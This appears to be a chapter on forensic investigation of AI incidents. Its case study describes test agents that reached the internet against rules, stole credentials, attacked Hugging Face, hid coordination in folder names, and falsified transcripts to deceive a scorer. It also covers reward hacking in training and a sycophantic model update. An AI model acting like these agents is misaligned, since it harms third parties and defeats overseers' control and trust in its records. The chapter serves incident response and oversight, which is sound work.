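Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first, following what is called the order of volatility. They usually start with the processor and memory, then copy the disks, and leave archives until last. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent nine-layer order for AI systems. The table shows a version adapted to the refund agent.

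| Layer | Example in the shop | When it disappears | Who may be able to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the AI chips | The model's internal activity as it reads a message | During the request or just after it | The developer, with equipment installed beforehand |
| 2. Context window | The full text the model received | When the request ends, unless software logged it | The shop |
| 3. Data in transit | A payment order on its way to the payment service | On arrival, unless software captured it | The shop |
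| 4. Memory of the computer running the agent | Cases the agent has not finished | When the computer restarts | The shop |
| 5. Logs of requests and answers | The refusal sent to a customer | When somebody deletes them, if they ever existed | The shop and the developer |
| 6. Documents the agent can look up | The returns policy | When staff edit them | The shop |
| 7. Records of the agent's actions, and its saved memory | A note that a customer has complained before | When later runs overwrite them, if anything saved them | The shop |
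| 8. Model weights, the numbers that training produces | The language model itself | Rarely, while the developer keeps that version | The developer |
| 9. Training data and history | Examples that taught the model to handle complaints | Rarely | The developer |

Investigators should first collect the most volatile evidence they can reach, even if more durable evidence would explain more. On Saturday, the employee can't reach the first layer. She can save any context windows and network traffic that software still holds, copy the computer's memory, and then export the logs and take a dated copy of the returns policy. She should write to the developer that afternoon, because it may delete its logs or update the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators with only black-box access to make such requests early.

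Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the main difficulty the "volatility reachability inversion". The evidence closest to the error disappears within moments unless someone has arranged to record it. The most durable evidence, such as the weights and training data, often explains the most about a failure's origin, but it stays with the developer. The injured party is therefore likely to arrive too late for the short-lived evidence and to lack access to the rest.

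In the Hugging Face case, the company could see which credentials the intruder took and which outside addresses appeared in its records. The agents' transcripts, their messages to each other and the experimental model were all at OpenAI, so Hugging Face could establish that someone had broken in but needed OpenAI's records to learn what task the agents had been trying to complete.

The order is a sensible starting point, but the shop shouldn't follow it mechanically. The shop keeps full transcripts for a year, while an employee may change the returns policy that afternoon, so it should copy the policy (the sixth layer) before the transcripts (the fifth). Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold and say nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

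### Warning the people affected

The people who can still limit the damage need a warning most urgently. On Saturday, these are the bank, which can hold payments, and the payment company. If the agent has revealed personal details, the affected customers also need to know. The model developer should hear about the incident early too, since other companies may be using the same model for refunds.

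Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from an association of AI developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so they can learn from each other. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority. A company could do both without telling a victim, so the shop needs a separate list of customers and partners to contact.

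OpenAI warned some parties quickly. It found the takeover of its package server on 5 July and told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the vulnerability the next day. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company immediately, before it knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's reply helped establish that they were. Warning others before the cause is certain can therefore speed up an investigation.

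Other warnings may have come much later. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, claims that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model. Mitiga's business gives him an interest in the subject, and the figures don't show how much of each delay came before the developer discovered the breach, when it couldn't have warned anyone.

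The shop's first message can be short. It should state what happened, when, what the customer should do, and when more information will follow. It shouldn't give a cause yet, because an early guess may be wrong and the shop would then have to defend or withdraw it.

### What official guidance covers

NIST's general guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, dates from 2004 and reached its third revision in 2025. The guide covers cybersecurity incidents, as Nelson (2026) notes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. An error such as a refund agent misreading dates doesn't fit well, because nobody has attacked the agent. At workshops in 2025, NIST heard repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI incidents (NIST, 2026).

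More than 400 people from government, industry, research and civil society took part in the workshop on 14 May 2026. ExecutiveGov summarises the gaps that NIST's report on the workshop identifies:

- Conventional tools watch networks, computers and accounts, and may miss a planted instruction or a change in a model's behaviour. Participants wanted records of the agent's reasoning and actions as well.
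- Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can act through several connected services. Responders may have to withdraw its credentials and permissions instead.
- An AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.
- Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the technical records. Participants wanted contracts to include duties to report incidents and provide evidence, as well as rights to audit.

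MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that workshop participants expected some failures to develop faster than people can respond. The workshop took place two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, which confirmed several of these concerns. Repairing one server didn't contain the agents, and a response that took hours gave them time to get further.

MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its guide with a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part would be more useful for most refund errors. For now, the shop can adapt the general guide and address the fourth gap in its next contract with the model developer. The contract should require the developer to keep the relevant records when the shop reports an incident, and to provide a phone line staffed on Saturdays.

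NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published more specific guidance on 16 October 2026, with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

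National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and these actions compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. By that standard, OpenAI's staff saw at least a near-miss in May, when agents reached the internet against the rules.

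The agencies don't count an action as a control incident if an attacker's planted instruction caused it, because they treat the action as instructed. That distinction is useful for statistics, but responders may need days to find out whether there was such an instruction. The shop should use the same emergency procedure in either case and choose the category later.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes practices that would have been relevant in July. Operators should define each agent's permitted actions and can place decoys, called canaries, in areas where an agent has no reason to go. They should have a policy for shutting agents down when an agent misbehaves, a monitor fails or someone tampers with a monitor. They should preserve as much of the model's weights and working environment as an investigation needs. Before a restart, they should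 check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk.

The check before a restart is important, but it works best against known errors. Before resuming its tests on 7 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but agents found another. After Saturday's incident, the shop could therefore let its agent handle only 5 per cent of requests at first and have staff approve every payment. A flaw that the repair missed would then do little damage before someone noticed it.

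TechRadar's columnist objects that the October guidance addresses the organisations running the agents and neglects the agents' potential victims. He also points out that the monitoring it names covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but omits accounts and access tokens. He sells security services, but the events of July support him on this point. Account activity triggered OpenAI's alert on 19 July, and stolen credentials helped link the two investigations.

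The shop can rehearse all this. At the NIST workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, described a 60-minute role-play in which participants face decisions about a fictional AI system. The shop's staff could act out the Saturday alert, with the engineer away and the developer's helpline closed. They should time how long it takes to withdraw the agent's permission to pay, because every ten minutes of delay would cost £1,000.

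## Reconstructing what the system did

After Saturday's alert, the shop has a paused agent and copies of its records. An investigator now has to work out what the agent did, in what order, and to how many customers. How certain she can be depends on which records she can get, how she chooses which ones to read, and whether outside evidence confirms them.

### What each level of access can support

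Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow their invented financial assistant, which steered clients towards a fraudulent product, through to the findings of its three investigators.

| Investigator | What they examine | What they find | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (white-box) | The model and its training data | A link between the behaviour and poisoned examples in fine-tuning, a late stage of training | High |
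| Firm (grey-box) | Instructions, retrieved documents, tool records and policy checks | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator (black-box) | Outputs, and a surrogate, which is a substitute model that imitates the original | The harmful advice was systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

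The grades are plausible, but they come from a made-up case, so they illustrate the idea without testing it. Access is also only a rough guide to how strong a particular claim is. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the developer's methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to repeat. The developer may also prefer a finding of poisoned data, since that makes the developer look like a victim.

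The report in the example rates the externally observed behaviour as low confidence because the model has since changed. That rating is right for a claim about how the original model would answer other clients, but too low for a claim about what it told these ones. If the regulator holds authentic transcripts, it can be very confident that the assistant gave the advice, even though it can't say why.

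### From 1.2 million entries to 70,000 messages

Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had different levels of access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. Their investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, working within dates that OpenAI had set. They had close to grey-box access. They could read the agents' transcripts, including the raw chain of thought, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI retrieved the records for them. They also couldn't run the experimental model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

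The investigators' first source was the message board. The agents had written their messages as folder names on the internal package server, and OpenAI copied the part of the server that held the main board. The copy contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz", a prefix that made messages appear first when an agent listed the folders.

Most of those 1.2 million entries were pieces of files. The agents had cut files up, often into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and posted each piece as a separate entry. Wijk and colleagues grouped pieces with matching names and numbering, then tried to decode each group. They identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. The 5,855 files accounted for 87 per cent of the entries, or about 179 entries per file. Regrouping reduced the 1.2 million entries to just over 70,000 messages and files.

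Without this step, someone who counted every entry as a message would have overstated the agents' communication about seventeenfold. Decoding is a good check on the grouping, because pieces from different files would rarely fit together into a working file. About 82,000 entries still fitted no category, and most looked like further pieces of files.

The "zz" filter could have missed messages that lacked the prefix, so Wijk and colleagues also worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million entries. Most were traces of agents trying to cheat on cyber tasks and didn't look like deliberate messages. The agents had also communicated elsewhere, including on another board on the same server that had started about five hours before the main one. OpenAI estimates that the copied part holds at least 95 per cent of the messages that agents exchanged through the server. Wijk and colleagues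 found this estimate consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully.

### Two ways of choosing transcripts

Transcripts show what the agents did, beyond what they told each other in messages. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses or the vulnerabilities that the agents used. This kind of search quickly finds the most dramatic moments, but it can miss an agent that helped in a way nobody thought to search for.

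To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the transcripts for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. With only 15 messages the estimate is imprecise, since three out of 15 is compatible with any share from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them. Allowing for matches that the search missed, the transcripts OpenAI had selected for their connection with the attack held roughly 30 per cent of the attack activity.

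For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied every transcript from the hacking test between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier ones and brought the total to about 1,300. Anyone with access can repeat such a search, and it doesn't depend on a theory of how the attack worked. However, the search would miss an agent that took part without using the board.

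Wijk and colleagues then traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, they could identify only the agent that sent the message, or an agent whose script had probably sent it. They could not trace the last one at all.

They conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the messages. The sample only just supports "over 95 per cent". By the same arithmetic used for test results, with one failure in 100, the true share of missing messages could be as high as 4.7 per cent. They also estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and the 93 exact matches are compatible with about 86 to 97 per cent.

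Fragments were missing mainly because some transcripts ended too early and others had gaps where an agent's sandbox had reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the record of what it had done since, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noted in its chain of thought that it saw messages it didn't remember sending. Wijk and colleagues separately estimated the loss from resets, based on how long they lasted. Their estimate of 3 to 4 per cent is consistent with the tracing test.

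The larger set changed the findings as well as the percentages. Wijk and colleagues did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified some of their own records. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, was the name of an agent. They had described the gap in the data in their second draft, and OpenAI invited them back to fill it. If investigators publish a confident account of an incomplete set, nobody has a reason to provide the missing data.

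### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but didn't record when each action happened, so an investigator can't tell whether an agent discovered a technique or read about it on the board.

Wijk and colleagues looked for places where an agent had happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then estimated the times in between by counting steps. If a command at step 10 returned 14:00 and another at step 50 returned 14:20, they would place step 20 at 14:05. The method assumes that every step takes equally long, so one slow command can make the estimates wrong.

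In one of two tests, they hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two, in about 139,000 cases. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. However, known times tend to occur close together, so this test mostly covers stretches where estimating is easy.

For the second test, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions in its own records. The agent had seen the time at ten of them, and those times matched the records to within seconds. The other ten fell between such actions, and their estimated times were correct to within a few minutes. This test can reveal faults that the first can't, such as a misread clock that makes a whole series of times wrong in the same way. Neither test checked the estimates for actions before the first known time in a transcript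 or after the last, and Wijk and colleagues warn that some of those may be hours off.

Contradictions can reveal errors that a test misses. One apparently falsified record seemed to date from before the message board existed. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the transcript was probably out of order, the estimated time was wrong, or the record wasn't falsified. An investigator can search for such contradictions, for instance by listing every reply that appears to come before its question.

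### Records that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that an agent had falsified. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test. According to the agents' reasoning text, they wanted to deceive the hacking test's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The investigators had to rely on the same records, although the agents were not trying to deceive them.

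The true number is probably higher, because the search that produced the 96 cases missed several that Wijk and colleagues found in other ways. More skilful falsification might also leave no trace in a transcript. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they would expect to have seen some cases between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. The argument is reasonable, but it depends partly on a search that missed some of the crude ones.

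As with the shop's payment log, the best protection is a second record that the agent can't write to. The message board doesn't fully qualify, because agents had gained administrator rights over the package server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, and could probably edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. They had no transcripts from after 13 July, so they couldn't rule out later deletions.

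### An analyst that had taken part

Three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. It ran about 5 per cent of the agents, and the experimental model ran the rest.

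Some of its mistakes were ordinary. An analysing agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysing agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When Wijk and colleagues asked a second analysing agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it.

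The second opinion was of little use because it came from the same model as the first and could share its blind spots. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

These problems affect some findings more than others. When an analysing agent traces a message to its writer, it points to a specific line that a person can check. The figure of roughly 700 attacking agents is less certain because it depends on the model's classification of each transcript. The impression that the agents cooperated skilfully has even weaker support, because the model chose and summarised many of the examples behind it.

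An easy improvement would be to have people read a random set of passages before they see the model's summaries, then count how often their readings differ from the summaries. A model from another developer could also analyse part of the data. OpenAI would understandably hesitate to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on OpenAI's own machines.

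### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that its staff first tried to investigate the attack with leading models through their developers' services. The safeguards on those services blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own systems, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. They analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. At that point, they still didn't know which model had attacked them.

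On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. The agents had taken over a computing environment at another company and used it as a base. While fighting off the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that base. It then matched them with logs from its own platform.

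The two kinds of log make up for each other's weaknesses. The agents' logs include preparations that never reached Hugging Face, but the agents could have altered them. The platform's logs were harder for the agents to control but show only what reached the platform. An action that appears in both is far more certain than one that appears in only one. The 17,600 actions are only those Hugging Face could recover, so the true total may be higher.

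noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, 44 per cent of the total. Wijk and colleagues found that traffic on the message board also peaked that day. The first count comes from the attacked company and the second from OpenAI's package server, so their agreement is good evidence that the attack was at its height then.

On other points, OpenAI's records showed what Hugging Face couldn't see. Hugging Face's summary describes "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents. Hugging Face also inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. After reading the reasoning text, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face had presented its view as an inference, so it has no statement of fact to withdraw.

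Its claim about customers' data is worded with the same care. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes what seems to be an earlier wording, in which the only customer content the agent accessed was a set of challenge solutions in five datasets. The version that Schneier quotes makes a weaker claim and gives the basis for it, saying that the names and files of the five datasets "suggest a connection" with the challenges.

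The evidence also contained much misleading material. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the agents' monologues were mixed in with the events. Code from the hacking test looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face couldn't tell the test code from real rootkits and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, recommends rebuilding over reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. This is good advice for restoring a service, because a company can replace a suspicious file without knowing what it does. However, an investigator needs a copy of the file before the company replaces it.

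Even accounts based on the developer's records can differ. OpenAI reports that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials and posted them on the message board. Wijk and colleagues say the agent found two working credentials. Both could be right if the other 12 had expired, but OpenAI also says the agent confirmed that the accounts had write access, which suggests that more than two worked. Hugging Face could probably settle the question by checking its records of those 14 accounts.

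### Reconstruction from public traces

Outsiders can sometimes investigate without help from either side. During the intrusion, the security company HiddenLayer noticed two public repositories that the agents were using to store and exchange material. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* reports that the company's software catalogued 547 objects and retrieved 510 of them. They included the source code of dozens of tools, four systems for controlling hacked machines, command output, and files taken in the breach.

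The collection is valuable because HiddenLayer made it independently, while the attack was still going on. The repositories' change histories can also help date the material. But a tool in a repository may never have run, and the files alone don't reveal which agent wrote them or why. To show that a tool was part of the attack, an investigator would have to match it with an action in Hugging Face's timeline or in a transcript.

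The 37 objects that HiddenLayer couldn't retrieve may also differ from the rest, for instance if the agents deleted the most sensitive ones first. Some of what it did retrieve was stolen, and an outsider who finds such files should warn the victim before analysing them.

### Reconstructing the refund errors

The shop can use the same methods on a much smaller scale. Suppose the agent refused 27,000 refund requests as too late in the past three months, and the shop suspects that the agent sometimes confused the day and the month. So far, 150 customers have complained, and the agent misread the date in 120 of those cases.

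Those complaints can't show how common the error is, because customers are more likely to complain about a refusal that is wrong. The investigator should instead draw 200 refusals at random. If 14 of them involve a misread date, the estimated rate is 7 per cent, with a range of about 4 to 11 per cent. The shop then owes between roughly 1,100 and 3,000 customers an apology and a fresh decision. To find them all, it also needs to search for every refusal for lateness in which the day of purchase was 12 or lower and so could be misread as a month.

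She should draw the sample from the mail server's record of refusal emails instead of the agent's transcripts, because the agent doesn't write that record and it therefore provides a second source. If she can find transcripts for only 190 of the 200 emails, she knows that about 5 per cent of the transcripts are missing. She should count those ten cases as unknown, because whatever lost the transcripts may also have affected the decisions.

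Her report can then grade each claim by the evidence for it:

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refused the customer's refund on 20 April | The transcript and the customer's copy of the email agree | High |
| It read 3 April as 4 March | The transcript counts 47 days since the purchase, and the order system shows 03/04 | High |
| It made the same mistake with 1,100 to 3,000 customers | 14 cases in a random sample of 200 | Medium, because the range allows for chance but not for errors in reading the transcripts |
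| The mistakes began when the developer updated the model | The earliest case in the sample came two days after the update | Low, because earlier cases may lie outside the sample and other things may have changed that week |

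## Establishing why it happened

The investigator now knows that the agent refused a refund the shop owed because it read 3 April as 4 March, but she doesn't know why it misread the date. For her purposes, a cause is a condition without which the error wouldn't have happened, or would have happened less often. The only possible cause she has identified is the developer's model update, which came two days before the first misreading in her sample. The developer has something to explain if the update caused the error, as does the shop if it changed something that same week.

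### Three kinds of factor

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's error into three kinds:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the feedback and methods used in training, the standing instructions, and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion: the task, the tools, and the information the agent finds.
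- Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent does with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice wrongly.

The scheme draws on methods for analysing human error in fields such as aviation. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only for a fault that an observer can see in an agent's output or behaviour, and they don't assume that the agent thinks like a person. The table applies the scheme to the refund of 20 April.

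| Kind | Possible factor | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| System | The instructions don't mention that the day comes before the month | The instructions in force that day |
| System | The model learnt mostly from American dates | The developer's training records |
| System | The developer's update made the model worse at dates | A comparison of the two versions |
| Context | The order record gives "03/04" and doesn't name the month | The order system |
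| Cognitive | The agent misunderstood the date | The transcript |

The transcript rules out several other cognitive errors. The agent noticed the date, applied the 30-day rule correctly to the wrong number of days, and sent the refusal it had decided on. But saying that it misunderstood the date mostly restates what happened. Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the incident and trace them back to system and contextual factors, so the investigator still has to find which of those factors led to the misunderstanding.

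Some factors fit two categories. The shop could describe the same ambiguity as a gap in the instructions or as a badly written order record. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps because the categories are meant to suggest remedies, and here they suggest two. The scheme produces hypotheses, which the investigator still has to test.

### Changing one condition at a time

The most direct test is a replay. The investigator runs the recorded case many times, changes one condition, runs it many more times, and compares how often the error occurs in each set of runs.

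A single replay can easily miss an intermittent error. If an agent misreads a date 30 per cent of the time, one replay will come out right 70 per cent of the time, and an engineer may close the case as impossible to reproduce. Even five replays would all come out right 17 per cent of the time.

Suppose the developer still offers the previous version of the model, and the investigator replays the coat case 200 times under each of four conditions.

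| Condition | Misread dates | Rate | Change from the recorded case (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 60 of 200 | 30% | |
| Previous version of the model | 44 of 200 | 22% | −8 points (−17 to +1) |
| Date written as "3 April" | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | −29.5 points (−36 to −23) |
| Instructions add that the day comes first | 6 of 200 | 3% | −27 points (−34 to −20) |

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and each comes from *n* runs, the interval for the difference is approximately

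(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

The difference between the two model versions is 8 points, plus or minus 8.6. The update may have made the agent somewhat worse, but the test can't rule out that it made no difference. If 1,000 runs of each version gave the same rates, the interval would narrow to 4 to 12 points.

The update is a poor explanation, because the previous version also misread the date in about a fifth of runs. Something else must explain why the errors started that week. According to the order system's change log, the shop's IT staff shortened dates from "3 April" to "03/04" the day after the update, to fit a new screen.

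The missing instruction is harder to classify. Adding it prevents nearly all the errors, so adding it is a good fix. But it was also missing in the months when dates were spelled out and nothing went wrong, so its absence can't explain why the errors began when they did.

A customer may also ask whether the update caused *her* refusal. Out of 100 replays with the new model, about 30 go wrong, and with the old one about 22 would have gone wrong anyway. If the update never prevented an error that the old version would have made, it accounts for 8 of the 30, or

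(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / *p*₁ = 0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 27%

The same calculation for the date format gives 98 per cent, so her refusal almost certainly depended on the short date and probably didn't depend on the update. These figures apply only to this order. The investigator should replay a random sample of other customers' cases before extending the figures to them.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

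A language model's output is normally partly random. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one. If the model gives "April" a probability of 70 per cent and "March" 30 per cent, repeated identical requests will produce both. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, so that every replay makes the same draws.

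A fixed seed may not be enough to reproduce a model's output, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits and adds 1.0, 0.04 and 0.04. If it starts from the left, 1.04 rounds to 1.0, and adding the last 0.04 gives 1.0 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08, and the total of 1.08 rounds to 1.1. A model does a huge number of these additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then differ as well.

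Replay also requires the model that made the error, and developers withdraw old versions. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could no longer query the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could in principle restore the model from storage, but it would be much harder to recreate the other agents and their messages, or Hugging Face's systems as they were before the repairs. An investigator can test a similar model instead, but the results may not apply to the original. Without the version attestation discussed earlier, she may not know that she is testing a substitute.

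### Several changes at once: the flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation for the sycophancy, which a forum user reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account, in which the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward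 signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and reported no experiment that separated the changes. Such an experiment would be expensive, because three changes can be combined in eight ways and each combination needs its own trained model. Testing each change separately, as OpenAI had done before the release, can miss the problem. One change might raise the share of flattering answers from 2 to 3 per cent by itself, but to 20 per cent when another change is present.

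The previous version gave more balanced answers, which is strong evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem. OpenAI blames user ratings. This is plausible, because people often approve of those who agree with them, but it remains a hypothesis.

OpenAI could explain much more firmly why it had released the update, because that depended on decisions its staff could remember and document. None of its launch tests measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. This explanation is more useful to a forum than the unfinished analysis of the training, because OpenAI could act on it without knowing which training change mattered most. It promised to test for flattery and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release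 even when the measurements look good.

### Several faults at once: Claude's three bugs

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three faults in the systems that run its models, which caused different symptoms on different machines.

| Fault | Effect | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model from 5 August, rising to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Anthropic identified the routing error and corrected it |
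| A wrong setting on one type of chip | From 25 August, stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Anthropic identified the change and reversed it on 2 September |
| A bug in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5; fits users' complaints about Opus 3; Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 |

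The complaints seemed to contradict each other because the faults overlapped, and no single cause explained them all. Some users had constant trouble because the system tended to send a conversation back to the same wrong server, while others noticed nothing. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the routing error much worse, but staff did not immediately connect the change with the jump in complaints.

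The compiler bug also shows how a reasonable diagnosis can be wrong. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable word sometimes vanished, and introduced a workaround. In August 2025, engineers traced the problem to parts of the calculation that rounded numbers differently. They corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, and this could depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

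Anthropic then isolated the faulty operation in a small program that failed on its specialised chips and worked on ordinary processors. This replay changed only one condition, so it is much stronger evidence of the cause than complaints that coincide with a release. Engineers who think they have found a cause should leave the old safeguard running while they test the repair.

Anthropic reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as well, although it had never reproduced the bug there. This was sensible because the old code was available, and a company needs less evidence to take a precaution than to state a cause. The postmortem distinguishes the precaution from the established cause by stating which models the bug is known to have affected.

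### Impossible tasks, persistence and peer messages

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to three conditions that coincided: some of the test's tasks were impossible, the agents kept working on them for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal.

Impossible tasks were strongly associated with discussion on the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. However, an unsolvable task also keeps an agent busy for longer, which may explain some of the association. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare solvable and unsolvable tasks among agents that had worked for the same length of time.

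A task that was never solved also isn't necessarily impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way, but only 22 per cent were never solved. Both figures could be right if models solved some tasks in unintended ways, since OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method.

The evidence on persistence is closer to an experiment. OpenAI set different limits on how much the agents could reason, and agents with higher limits joined the message board more often. The agents didn't choose their own limits, so the result can't simply reflect some agents already being more persistent than others. But longer runs could just have given agents more time to come across the board.

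Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack, and that agents achieved things together that a single agent probably couldn't have. The board clearly made the attack larger, but there is no comparison between agents that received peer messages and agents that worked alone, so nobody knows how many would have attacked Hugging Face without the board.

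OpenAI looked for earlier causes in the model's training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the experimental model. Rewarding it probably made it more likely, but the rise could have other causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a better test, in which researchers remove some of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, so it provides no check on this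 part of OpenAI's account.

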